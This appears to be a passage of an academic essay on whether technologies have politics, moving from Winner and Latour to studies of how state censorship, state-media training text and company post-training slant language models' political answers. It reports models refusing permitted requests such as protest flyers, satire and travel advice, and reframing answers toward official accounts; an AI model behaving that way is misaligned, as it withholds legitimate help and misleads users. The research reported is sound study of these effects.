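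Latour (2004), in *Which politics for which artifacts?*, adds that devices permit things as well as forbid them, and that their effects come to differ from what their designers planned. The architects of his Paris apartment building wanted to keep servants apart from their employers, so they built a wide staircase with a lift for the owners of the flats and a steep, narrow staircase to the small rooms on the sixth floor. Students now rent the servants' old rooms and climb the narrow stairs, which nobody planned and nobody could undo without demolishing the house. Latour also argues that critics who say a building merely "embodies" oppression unintentionally return to the idea of neutrality, since they treat the building as a passive carrier of someone else's power.

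The staircase seems to support Winner more than Latour admits. The architects did not foresee students, but their design still gives an easy route to people who can afford a flat and a hard one to people who can afford only a small room. Similarly, in the example of the boxes, a door-closer may work the same way for rich and poor, but if the people who carry packages are mostly poorer, it usually hinders poorer people. Connections between things and people follow social patterns, and a designer who knows these patterns can predict fairly well whom a device will hinder.

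### Winner's reply

Winner answered the constructivists in his 1993 essay "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty". He accepted that they had opened the "black box" of technology by showing how people argue over designs before settling on one. But he called the box they revealed "a remarkably hollow one" (quoted in Longo and Coeckelbergh).

He objected first that constructivists explained where technologies came from but showed little interest in how they affected people afterwards. He also asked who decides which social groups are relevant. A historian who follows the groups that shaped a design will find those with enough money or influence to take part, and will miss people who had no say, even if they lost their jobs because of the technology. Because constructivists studied one dispute at a time, they rarely asked why the same kinds of people kept losing. Finally, he objected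 that they declined to judge whether the results were good or bad.

A study of numerical control that followed only the groups that shaped it, for example, would leave out the machinists. But a careful constructivist can avoid this by looking for the people a design excluded. Pinch and Bijker counted women as a relevant group even though the high-wheeler kept most of them from riding, and Noble found out about the machinists by interviewing people in factories. Winner's criticism is strongest against the refusal to judge, because someone who treats every account of an effect as only one version among many has no basis for saying that anybody lost.

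### Recent revisions

Several recent writers have applied Winner's question to other subjects. Kean Birch's 2025 article "Do Artifacts Have Political Economy?" applies it to the economy, and Reiber cites the article among attempts to model the politics and political economy of technology. Economic questions matter to the second premise. A critic who looked at how the tomato harvester worked but not at who could afford one would misjudge why small growers disappeared.

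Longo and Coeckelbergh return to a 1983 essay in which Winner borrowed the phrase "forms of life" from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Winner argued that telephones, cars and electric light soon stop being merely tools, because people build their lives around them until "life would scarcely be thinkable without them". For example, putting a town's shops beside a motorway affects even residents who never drive. Winner's argument is a good answer to the claim that users decide, since many of the people affected are not users and could not opt out. But it is harder to test than a claim about a bridge, because no one can change a single device and keep the rest of a way of life the same.

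Longo and Coeckelbergh also argue that social media algorithms have politics in a different way from bridges. A bridge can discriminate consistently because it stays the same, whereas TikTok's recommendations keep changing in response to what users watch. This makes users partly responsible for what they see. But if engineers set the algorithm to keep people watching, that goal may stay the same for years while the recommended videos change every day. Longo and Coeckelbergh themselves grant that platforms have lasting features, such as moderation policies.

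Murray-Rust and colleagues propose discussing a language model's positionality, the position from which its text comes, instead of its bias. Bias means deviation from a standard. The law can supply one for a hiring program, but there is no agreed standard of the unbiased answer for a chatbot discussing poetry or socialism. The researchers report that 82 per cent of 189 papers on bias in AI gave no working definition of the word. People can describe and dispute a model's position without assuming that a neutral one exists. The term does not imply that the model is a person. Its position builds up in layers, from the training text through later tuning and the operator's instructions to the conversation itself.

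Separating the position of a model's creators, the behaviour they intend and the behaviour the model actually shows helps in tracing a slant, because the three can differ. But if every model has a position, applying the word "positionality" to a particular model is uninformative unless someone says what its position is and how far it is from the others. Researchers who measure the slants of language models therefore need a comparison, such as another model or a survey of the public, and need to state which one they used.

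### A narrower premise

Tools are not neutral as a general rule, but Pitt's argument shows that there is no need to look for opinions inside them. Interpretive flexibility and Latour's connections show that a design does not have one effect everywhere. The second premise can still hold if it is limited to the claim that, in stated circumstances, choosing one workable design over another makes a certain outcome more likely for a certain group. A speed bump on a school street easily fits this description, but Moses's bridges do not fit it while a ban already keeps buses off the parkways.

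Users have more control over some technologies than others. A wall leaves a pedestrian almost no choice, while someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer can rephrase the question, ask another chatbot or ignore the answer. But chatbot users can correct for a slant only if they notice it, and they have little to compare an answer with if they have never seen the one a different design would have given.

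## How states shape what AI models say

A government can slant a chatbot's answers by ordering the companies that build chatbots to keep certain content out, or by controlling the newspapers and websites whose text developers use to train their models. An order works only on companies the government has power over, but media control can also affect companies abroad, even if no official intends it to. Most of the evidence on both methods comes from China.

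### China's rules for chatbots

In the summer of 2023 the Chinese government issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the main provisions. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of virtues such as patriotism and harmony. It also bans content that incites separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Companies must use lawful training data, screen out illegal content and retrain models that produce it. Article 17 requires companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before releasing a service that could influence public opinion or help people organise. The regulator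 counted 238 services that completed this process in 2024.

As with social media, the state makes companies responsible for keeping forbidden content out of chatbots' answers, rather than writing the answers itself. The regulator audits the companies and can fine them or shut them down. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable sources of data and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic material. So companies applied the rules both to the training text and to the filters around the finished model. Because a phrase like "harming the nation's image" is vague, a cautious company has good reason to block more than an official would have demanded.

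The Chinese government states its aim in the text of the law, whereas Moses's aim for his bridges has to be inferred from one engineer's memory. Determining whether the law changes what models say requires separate evidence.

### What models built in China refuse to answer

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four from China and five from the United States. They took the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, except for Baidu's Ernie Bot, where they could not get that many.

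When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer about 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. The Chinese models' answers tended to be shorter, and some contained false claims. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses missed the key facts entirely, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models.

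Pan and Xu tested two other explanations. One is that Chinese models are trained on Chinese text, which has been heavily censored for decades. If this were the main cause, the models should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The other is that Chinese developers have different customers, or less money and computing power. That should affect answers to harmless questions too, but the gap between Chinese and American models mostly closed on the 30 least sensitive questions.

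The second test makes poor engineering an unlikely cause. It doesn't separate the effect of the 2023 law from other reasons to avoid these subjects, since Chinese internet companies already risked punishment under older censorship rules. The ChatGLM results suggest that the law itself may have mattered. Pan and Xu used a version released before the Measures took effect on 15 August 2023, and it refused least often of the four Chinese models. But this is only one model, and its academic origins may explain the difference.

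Pan and Xu warn that their study does not establish causation. That would require comparing versions of the same company's model from before and after the law, with little else changed. Compliance with the government's demands is still the most likely explanation, because the refusals are concentrated on subjects the state censors elsewhere, and the regulator checks how models handle those subjects.

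Some Western and Russian models withhold political information, as Chinese models do. Lijffijt and De Bie (2025) used the six official languages of the United Nations to ask 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures. Models from all three groups refused to answer or left out information, mostly in ways tailored to the audience in the developer's own country.

### From refusing to reframing

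When a model refuses to answer, users know they are missing something, but a fluent answer that repeats the government's account gives them no such warning. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, looked for both refusals and such answers in nine models that handle images and text, seven of them Chinese. They used 200 images on subjects such as Tibet, Xinjiang and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and also asked about some subjects by name. They collected 21,708 responses and used two other AI models to judge each one. A response counted as reframing if it promoted the official account, for example by describing tanks near Tiananmen Square as a "military parade".

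Four of the models were successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen.

| Model | Refused | Promoted the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Counting only refusals would make Qwen seem to have become more open. A search for typical refusal phrases found 73 per cent of the refusals but under 5 per cent of the reframed answers.

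The later models were also somewhat larger, and the last had a different internal structure. Their answers were about four times as long as the first model's, which gave the AI judges more text that might contain a slanted passage. Length can't fully explain the change, though, because Qwen3.5 wrote slightly shorter answers than Qwen3-VL and promoted the official account more often. Three human experts agreed only modestly on which answers were slanted. Both AI judges missed more than half of the answers that a majority of the experts considered slanted, so the true rates may be higher. These results cover only one company's models, and they don't show that Alibaba or the regulator planned the change.

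The evidence that Chinese models reframe more than others is weaker. One judge found slanted answers about 3.2 times as often in the Chinese models, and the other found them 1.6 times as often. With only two non-Chinese models, the difference was not statistically significant in a model-by-model comparison. But the difference was much larger for sensitive images than for harmless ones, as Pan and Xu had found with refusals.

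This kind of slant can spread to other countries along with the model. American companies have been adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, because they are cheap and work well. A company that runs such a model on its own computers avoids the filters on the Chinese developer's website but still gets any slant the model acquired in training. Yang and colleagues cite research that traced censorship in DeepSeek-R1 to the model's weights.

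Pan and Xu warn that foreign companies could unknowingly pass on this censorship. When they asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. A travel company that built an app on the model might never think to test for such a refusal. A company that knew about the problem could retrain the model, as the American company Perplexity did with DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

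### State media in the training text

A government can also influence models it has no power to regulate. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that state control of the media already does this through training data. They present six studies because they think no single one would settle the question.

The first study looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. It compared the collection's Chinese documents with about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to government scripts, and about 199,000 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. The researchers found long overlapping passages in 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64 per cent, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned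 particular political leaders or institutions, the share with such overlaps ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent.

Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Most of the rest were presumably copies, which a developer would miss by blocking official websites. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted only pages from state outlets' own sites, which made up 0.2 per cent of the Chinese pages in another collection. The matching documents from known sites made up about the same share of the first collection (12 per cent of 1.64 per cent). The two collections differ, so the similarity may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that counting only official sites finds a small part of the state's text.

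Companies do not publish the training data of most commercial models, so the second study tested what those models had memorised. The researchers took 20-word phrases typical of state media and gave each model the first ten words. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Opus, completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases. They did no better on common phrases from the rest of CulturaX, so their training data probably included the state's text.

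### Changing the text and keeping the model

The third study comes closest to changing a design while keeping everything else the same. Waight and colleagues started with Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta trained on little Chinese text. They continued pretraining separate copies, each on one of three sets of documents: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, or ordinary Chinese web text. They then asked each version the same 144 questions about China.

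A model retrained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model in almost 80 per cent of comparisons in Chinese, where 50 per cent would have meant no difference. The other two training sets also made the model's answers more favourable, but less so. The original model described China as an autocracy, as did the version trained on 64,000 documents of ordinary web text. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles produced the answer "China is a democratic country".

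This is strong evidence that the choice of training text can change a model's political answers, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect in commercial models. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* points out that recently added documents influence a model more. Developers of commercial models mix state media with trillions of other words and then do extensive post-training.

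In the retraining experiment, the effect was strongest in Chinese but also appeared in English and other languages. Waight and colleagues therefore expected commercial models trained on the same kind of text to be more favourable to China's government when answering in Chinese. In the fourth study, they asked models the same questions in English and Chinese. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each came from. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75 per cent of the time for questions about China, compared with about half the time for other questions. With an AI model as judge, the figure for questions about China ranged from 69 per cent for Claude Sonnet to 88 per cent for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern in answers to questions that real users had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

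People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English. The fourth and fifth studies cannot rule this out. The third suggests this is not the whole explanation, because scripted news shifted the model further than ordinary Chinese text did. But censorship also affects what ordinary people dare to write, and what they believe, so no sample of Chinese opinion is free of state influence. Ahmed and colleagues, whose work Yang and colleagues summarise, made a narrower comparison between the simplified characters used in mainland China and the traditional ones used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. They found signs of censorship even in Western models.

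### Thirty-seven countries

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds outside China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their main language, such as Vietnam, Poland and Turkmenistan. They put about 134 political questions per country to four models, in English and in the local language. The less free a country's press was, the more often the local-language answer was more favourable to its rulers than the English one. In the countries with the freest press, the language made little difference or the local-language answer was slightly more critical. The results were similar when the researchers compared the local language with Chinese or Spanish instead of English.

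Countries without a free press also differ from other countries in wealth, history and how much their people write online, and any of these could contribute. The amount of other text in a language probably matters a great deal. Li and colleagues found that state outlets supplied 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages in a large training collection, 8.3 per cent of the Turkmen pages and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian pages. But a small language does not have to depend on propaganda. State-funded media supplied 6.8 per cent of the Māori pages, all of them from editorially independent outlets.

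Li and colleagues also report that, among English pages from state media, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. State media's share of all English pages fell over the same period, from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent. These figures imply that controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent of all English pages, while independent public broadcasters fell from about 0.22 to 0.01 per cent. Much of the change came from late 2024 onwards, as many independent publishers stopped letting automated programs copy their pages. Some of it arises because the researchers applied 2025 labels to every year, and these count Voice of America as controlled. With 2022 labels, the controlled share of state media pages rises from 33 to 82 per cent.

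Waight and colleagues believe that governments have so far influenced models by accident, while trying to influence people. If so, this case resembles the tomato harvester more than McCormick's moulding machines, and a slant in a model's answers does not by itself show that a state is using the model as an instrument of rule. But governments now have a reason to try to influence models deliberately. They may not need to affect training, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. Li and colleagues gave models state media articles to consult about territorial disputes, and the answers moved towards the claims of the country that the articles came from. Articles in English, which governments write for foreigners, had the strongest effect.

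### The same tests on newer models

The models in the *Nature* paper were out of date by the time it appeared, so the team repeated its tests on newer ones and published the results on a companion website. The site's *Model Audit* page covers nine models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The comparison between countries gave a similar result with GPT-5.5. Some accounts mention 38 countries instead of 37 because, as *Cross-National Audit* explains, the researchers added China to the chart as a reference point.

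In the newer tests, unlike the old ones, a panel of six AI models judged most of the answers, and the researchers left out any question that a model refused in either language. This removed more than a fifth of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, probably including some of the most sensitive. According to *Memorization Evidence*, newer and larger models also completed more state media phrases from memory. But the researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write more, so their rates are hard to compare with the earlier ones.

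A model can show little difference between its Chinese and English answers and still be strongly slanted in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than its English one in only 59 per cent of comparisons, but its English answers were already strongly favourable. They described the country's system as "whole-process people's democracy", a Communist Party phrase. *Cross-Model Audit* also compares the models with one another in the same language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

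The two comparisons roughly correspond to the two kinds of influence. When one model answers differently in different languages, that suggests the influence of the text in each language. Differences between developers' models in the same language suggest the influence of what each developer did, whether under orders, from its own political preferences or through its choice of data. DeepSeek's model differs greatly from other developers' models in the same language, as expected of a company under Chinese regulation, but this comparison does not prove that regulation caused the difference.

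### American models and foreign rulers

American models can also be reluctant to criticise authoritarian leaders, even in English. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content, tested ten models from six companies for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026 its researchers, working from Australia, asked the models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) have laws that they use to punish criticism of the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

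On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about the restrictive places and 14 per cent of those about the others, but the rates varied widely.

| Model | Refusals, places that allow criticism | Refusals, places that punish it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

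Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes cited a rule against flyers about any political leader, yet it produced all five flyers requested about Donald Trump and none of the five about Xi Jinping. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, although that law did not apply to a user in Australia. The Board cautions that a model's explanation of its refusal is unreliable. It also says it cannot tell whether the differences came from training text, post-training or deliberate restrictions.

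People in Taiwan can criticise the government freely, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 per cent of requests about Taiwan and only 7.5 per cent of those about the other four free places. Taiwanese law cannot explain the difference. The model may have learned from its training text that Taiwan is a sensitive subject, or its developer may have trained it to avoid heated disputes.

Refusing to write a flyer also doesn't amount to supporting a ruler. When the models gave a yes-or-no opinion, they were less likely to recommend supporting the restrictive governments than the others. They were also less likely to say there were good reasons to join a protest against the restrictive governments, often because of the danger to protesters. This seems to be caution more than sympathy, though a dissident who wants a flyer gets no help, whatever the reason. Osmonbekov (2026) rightly notes in *‘Multi-part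 case study on China’s media’*, a *Fortune* article about this report and the *Nature* paper, that neither shows Beijing deliberately manipulating an American company.

### The American order against "woke AI"

The US government has tried to influence models through its own purchases. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14319*, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

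The order gave the White House budget office 120 days to write guidance for agencies. The guidance had to let companies meet the neutrality principle by disclosing things such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. It also had to allow exceptions for national security systems. New contracts must include the two principles, and a company that breaks them and fails to fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

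Officials were still turning such policies into purchasing rules more than a year later. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, reports that the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, had just issued a long-awaited contract clause on AI. Some earlier commenters were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that later that month the Pentagon sent its purchasing leaders guidance on supporting the order's two principles. To learn whether the order has changed any model, researchers would need to compare the answers of similar versions from before and after the contract terms applied.

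The order is much narrower than China's rules. A company that fails its test loses the government as a customer but can still sell the same model to everyone else, whereas a Chinese company that fails the security assessment cannot lawfully release its service to the public. The order says that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. The order could still affect private users if a company found it cheaper to maintain one model for everybody.

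The neutrality rule is itself ideological in some parts but not in others. People of any party could support a ban on hidden partisan judgments, and disclosure lets buyers decide for themselves. One of the order's examples is also a plain factual error, in which an image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings.

But the only ideology the order names is that of the president's opponents. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump as saying that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. The order's definition of DEI includes the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, some of which researchers can test. In 2004, for example, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that American employers responded about 50 per cent more often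 to résumés with white-sounding names than to similar ones with Black-sounding names. An answer about hiring that mentions this finding is truthful, but an official could read it as incorporating a forbidden concept.

The order is therefore partly ideological as written, although officials could apply its general rule fairly. It would be a convincing sign of fairness if an agency refused to buy a model that a developer had secretly tuned to favour the administration's own opinions.

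## How companies' choices shape the political slant of AI models

A company can slant a model politically without a government order, and without meaning to, by choosing the training text, hiring the people who rate answers and writing the rules they follow. But a slant may also come from the text available in a language or from the way researchers word their questions. A critic who wants to hold the company responsible has to separate the effects of its choices from these other causes.

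### Nineteen models describe 3,991 people

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared 19 models from eight countries by having them describe 3,991 politically relevant people, rather than asking for their opinions. More than half of these people were politicians or soldiers. Each model described each person in every official United Nations language it supported. The researchers then opened a new conversation, showed the model its own description and asked how the writer probably felt about the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They also labelled the people with 61 kinds of tag, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it, to see which kinds of people each model described positively.

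In English, French and Spanish, the models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality, minorities and the environment. In Russian, they were more favourable to supporters of Russia or the Soviet Union and to critics of the West, and in Chinese to supporters of the Chinese state.

The developer's region had a similar effect. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest, and were less favourable to people associated with equality and human rights. The gap was widest when models differed in both language and region. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

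Models from companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people linked with inclusion and sustainability, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, favoured people linked with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Baidu's model was more favourable to central planning than other Chinese models, and Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to disadvantaged groups.

The paper's title goes further than these results. Buyl and colleagues did not measure the ideology of any company's owners or staff, and they say they did not aim to identify causes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini, even though Musk created Grok partly to counter models he considered "woke". If owners' opinions decided the slant, Grok should have stood apart from its American rivals. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so part of the difference between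 models may come from what each classifies as praise. The findings are good evidence that models differ by region and language, but much weaker evidence that their makers' beliefs cause the differences.

### Which stage of training produces the slant

Researchers need to see the training text to trace a slant to its source. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training data of three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They took about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each collection and had two AI models label them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

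| Training text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3, preference pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

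Post-training data contained less political content than pretraining data, but that content was more one-sided. The labelling probably understates the leftward imbalance, because the AI models that labelled the documents missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones in tests.

Ceron and colleagues then put 239 statements from European voting guides to the models, presenting each statement 2,160 times in varied wording. They compared the answers with the positions that the training documents took on eight issues, including welfare, migration and the environment. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. For Olmo's base model, the correlation was already above 0.9, and it rose only slightly after post-training. On these issues, post-training seems to have strengthened an existing slant.

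A correlation across eight issues does not prove that the text caused the answers. The pretraining collections were also so similar (their average correlation was 0.96) that a model's answers would probably match a collection it was not trained on almost as well as its own. The experiment described earlier, in which researchers retrained copies of Llama 2 on Chinese state media and the answers changed, is stronger evidence of a causal link.

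These results fit poorly with the idea that models simply inherit their makers' politics. A non-profit institute in Seattle built Olmo, and a research institute owned by the government of Abu Dhabi built Falcon, yet their models leaned in nearly the same direction on the eight issues. Both institutes relied on English web pages.

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about models' attitudes to countries. They tested seven base models and the chat versions developers had made from them. They wrote short accounts of disputes, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, and asked the models which side had acted more justifiably. They also asked which had acted less justifiably, and swapped the countries' roles, so that a habit of picking the first answer would not look like a preference.

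Six of the seven base models were close to neutral about China. In six of the seven pairs of base and chat models, post-training moved the model towards China if its developer was Chinese and away from China if its developer was Western. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most, from a base version that was roughly even, despite being trained mainly on Chinese text, to a chat version that favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1.

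Seven pairs is a small sample, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up strongly favourable to China. Bladon and Bent accept that base models may have leanings that a multiple-choice test does not reveal. Still, the change in Qwen is too large to dismiss, and because the base and chat versions share the same pretraining, Alibaba's later choices are the likely cause.

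Post-training does not always add to a slant. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tuned to follow instructions showed less bias on average than base models (0.346 against 0.432 on its scale), though the overall pattern was similar. Pretraining may give a model its general outlook, while post-training can sharply change its answers on subjects the developer cares about, which would reconcile these findings. Testing this would require asking the same pairs of models the same questions about both welfare and foreign countries.

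### The choices a company makes

Companies have limited control over pretraining text because they can only select from what people have written. Ceron and colleagues found that different ways of filtering the web barely changed the direction of the slant, although they changed its strength on foreign policy and free-market economics.

Companies have much more control over the people who rate answers. *Autocompleting inequality* (Zajko, 2025) is a sociologist's study of this work. In 2022 OpenAI gave the raters of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, 16 pages of instructions with definitions and examples. Its researchers acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the raters' preferences, and that the instructions, the pay and the employer had influenced those preferences. Zajko cites Miceli and Posada, who analyzed 210 sets of instructions and found that the instructions left much out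 and that raters learned to guess what the client wanted. A rater's private politics may therefore matter less than what the rater thinks the company will accept.

Some companies write down the character they want a model to have. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits that the company rewards in training, such as answering so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal" and respecting traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views. These traits are political choices, even if a reader agrees with them, because a company that wanted its model to question every tradition would reward different ones.

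Finally, a company can change a model's behaviour without retraining it. It can use a system prompt to specify which terms the model should use or when it should present both sides. It can also rewrite a user's request. When OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 3 in 2023, it said ChatGPT would add details such as "middle-aged Filipino man" to vague requests, to make the people in the pictures more varied. In August 2024 Zajko asked for a portrait of a veterinarian 40 times and got racially uniform pictures, like the examples OpenAI had shown from before it introduced the rewriting. OpenAI may have weakened the rewriting, but outsiders could not tell because the company did not publish what it had done.

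### Whether political tests of models are reliable

Researchers often test models with the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places the respondent on an economic and a social axis. Respondents must choose one of four degrees of agreement with each statement. Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that a model's result depends heavily on how researchers force it to choose. Models gave different answers when the researchers reworded the questions or the instruction to choose, and when the models could reply freely.

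This instability arises partly because a model calculates a probability for each possible next token, so a small change in wording can change its answer when "agree" and "disagree" are about equally likely. Models can also favour an option because of its position in the list. Few people ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, and Rozado (2025) objects in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that forced choices do not reflect ordinary use, in which bias is likely to be subtler.

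A result near the centre is also ambiguous, because a model that answered at random would score there too. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) raises the possibility that the smallest models often appear centrist only because they respond weakly to the questions.

In October 2026, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri tested how much the result depends on language (*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*). They gave the questionnaire to five models in English, Spanish and French, four times in each language. The economic axis runs from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right).

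| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.7 | −3.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7 | −5.7 | −6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.7 | −5.8 | −7.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.3 | −6.3 | −6.0 |
| Mistral Large | −4.9 | −6.6 | −6.2 |

All five models were left of centre economically in every language, and 14 of the 15 results were also on the libertarian side of the social axis. But the order of the models changed with the language. Mistral Large was the least left-wing of the five in English and the most left-wing in Spanish. On each axis, four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped places between English and each other language. Some of these swaps mean little, since the three OpenAI models were almost tied in English on the economic axis.

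A poor translation could have produced such differences, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeated the test with independent machine translations. Twelve of the 13 differences that had not depended on a handful of questions remained. Some smaller differences appeared, disappeared or changed direction. Other tests show a smaller effect of language. Weeber and colleagues, in a study cited by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, used statements from voting guides in five western European languages and found very few significant differences.

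It is therefore fairly safe to say that most models lean left and libertarian on this questionnaire. A claim that one company's model is slightly further left than another's should name the language and questionnaire used, because it may not hold for any other language or questionnaire. Some slants are large enough to show up however researchers ask. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the language shifted models' positions more than any other method tested, but that DeepSeek consistently supported the Chinese government while most of the other eight models took the opposite side.

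### Dominant ideology or commercial caution

If companies do tilt their models, their motive might be to defend a social order or simply to protect their sales. *Propaganda is All You Need* (Kronlund-Drouault, 2024) argues that the motive is to defend a social order. It draws on Marx's idea of a dominant ideology, the beliefs of the ruling class that a society comes to treat as objective truth. Because AI companies are capitalist firms, Kronlund-Drouault expects them to align models with the interests of their class. The models would then seem neutral because most people already accept their assumptions.

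The evidence for this is thin. Kronlund-Drouault trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on Trotskyist writing and measured the distances between certain words in its embedding space, a numerical map on which related words are usually close together. The distance between "fascism" and "capitalism" fell from 2,199 to 385, while the distance between "communism" and "authoritarianism" rose from 1,523 to 5,345. Kronlund-Drouault acknowledges cherry-picking the words. The experiment suggests that partisan text changes a model's associations, but not that commercial developers have given their models a capitalist slant. Kronlund-Drouault also admits that the theory in its simple form cannot explain political conflicts over gender.

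A more basic problem is that almost no result could count against the theory, because a pro-business answer can be taken to reveal the dominant ideology and a balanced answer to conceal it. The models that Ceron and colleagues tested favoured a larger welfare state and opposed free-market economic policy, views that a capitalist would not be expected to teach them. A Marxist could reply that a welfare state leaves private ownership in place. A fairer test would be to ask models about ownership, such as whether workers should control the companies that employ them.

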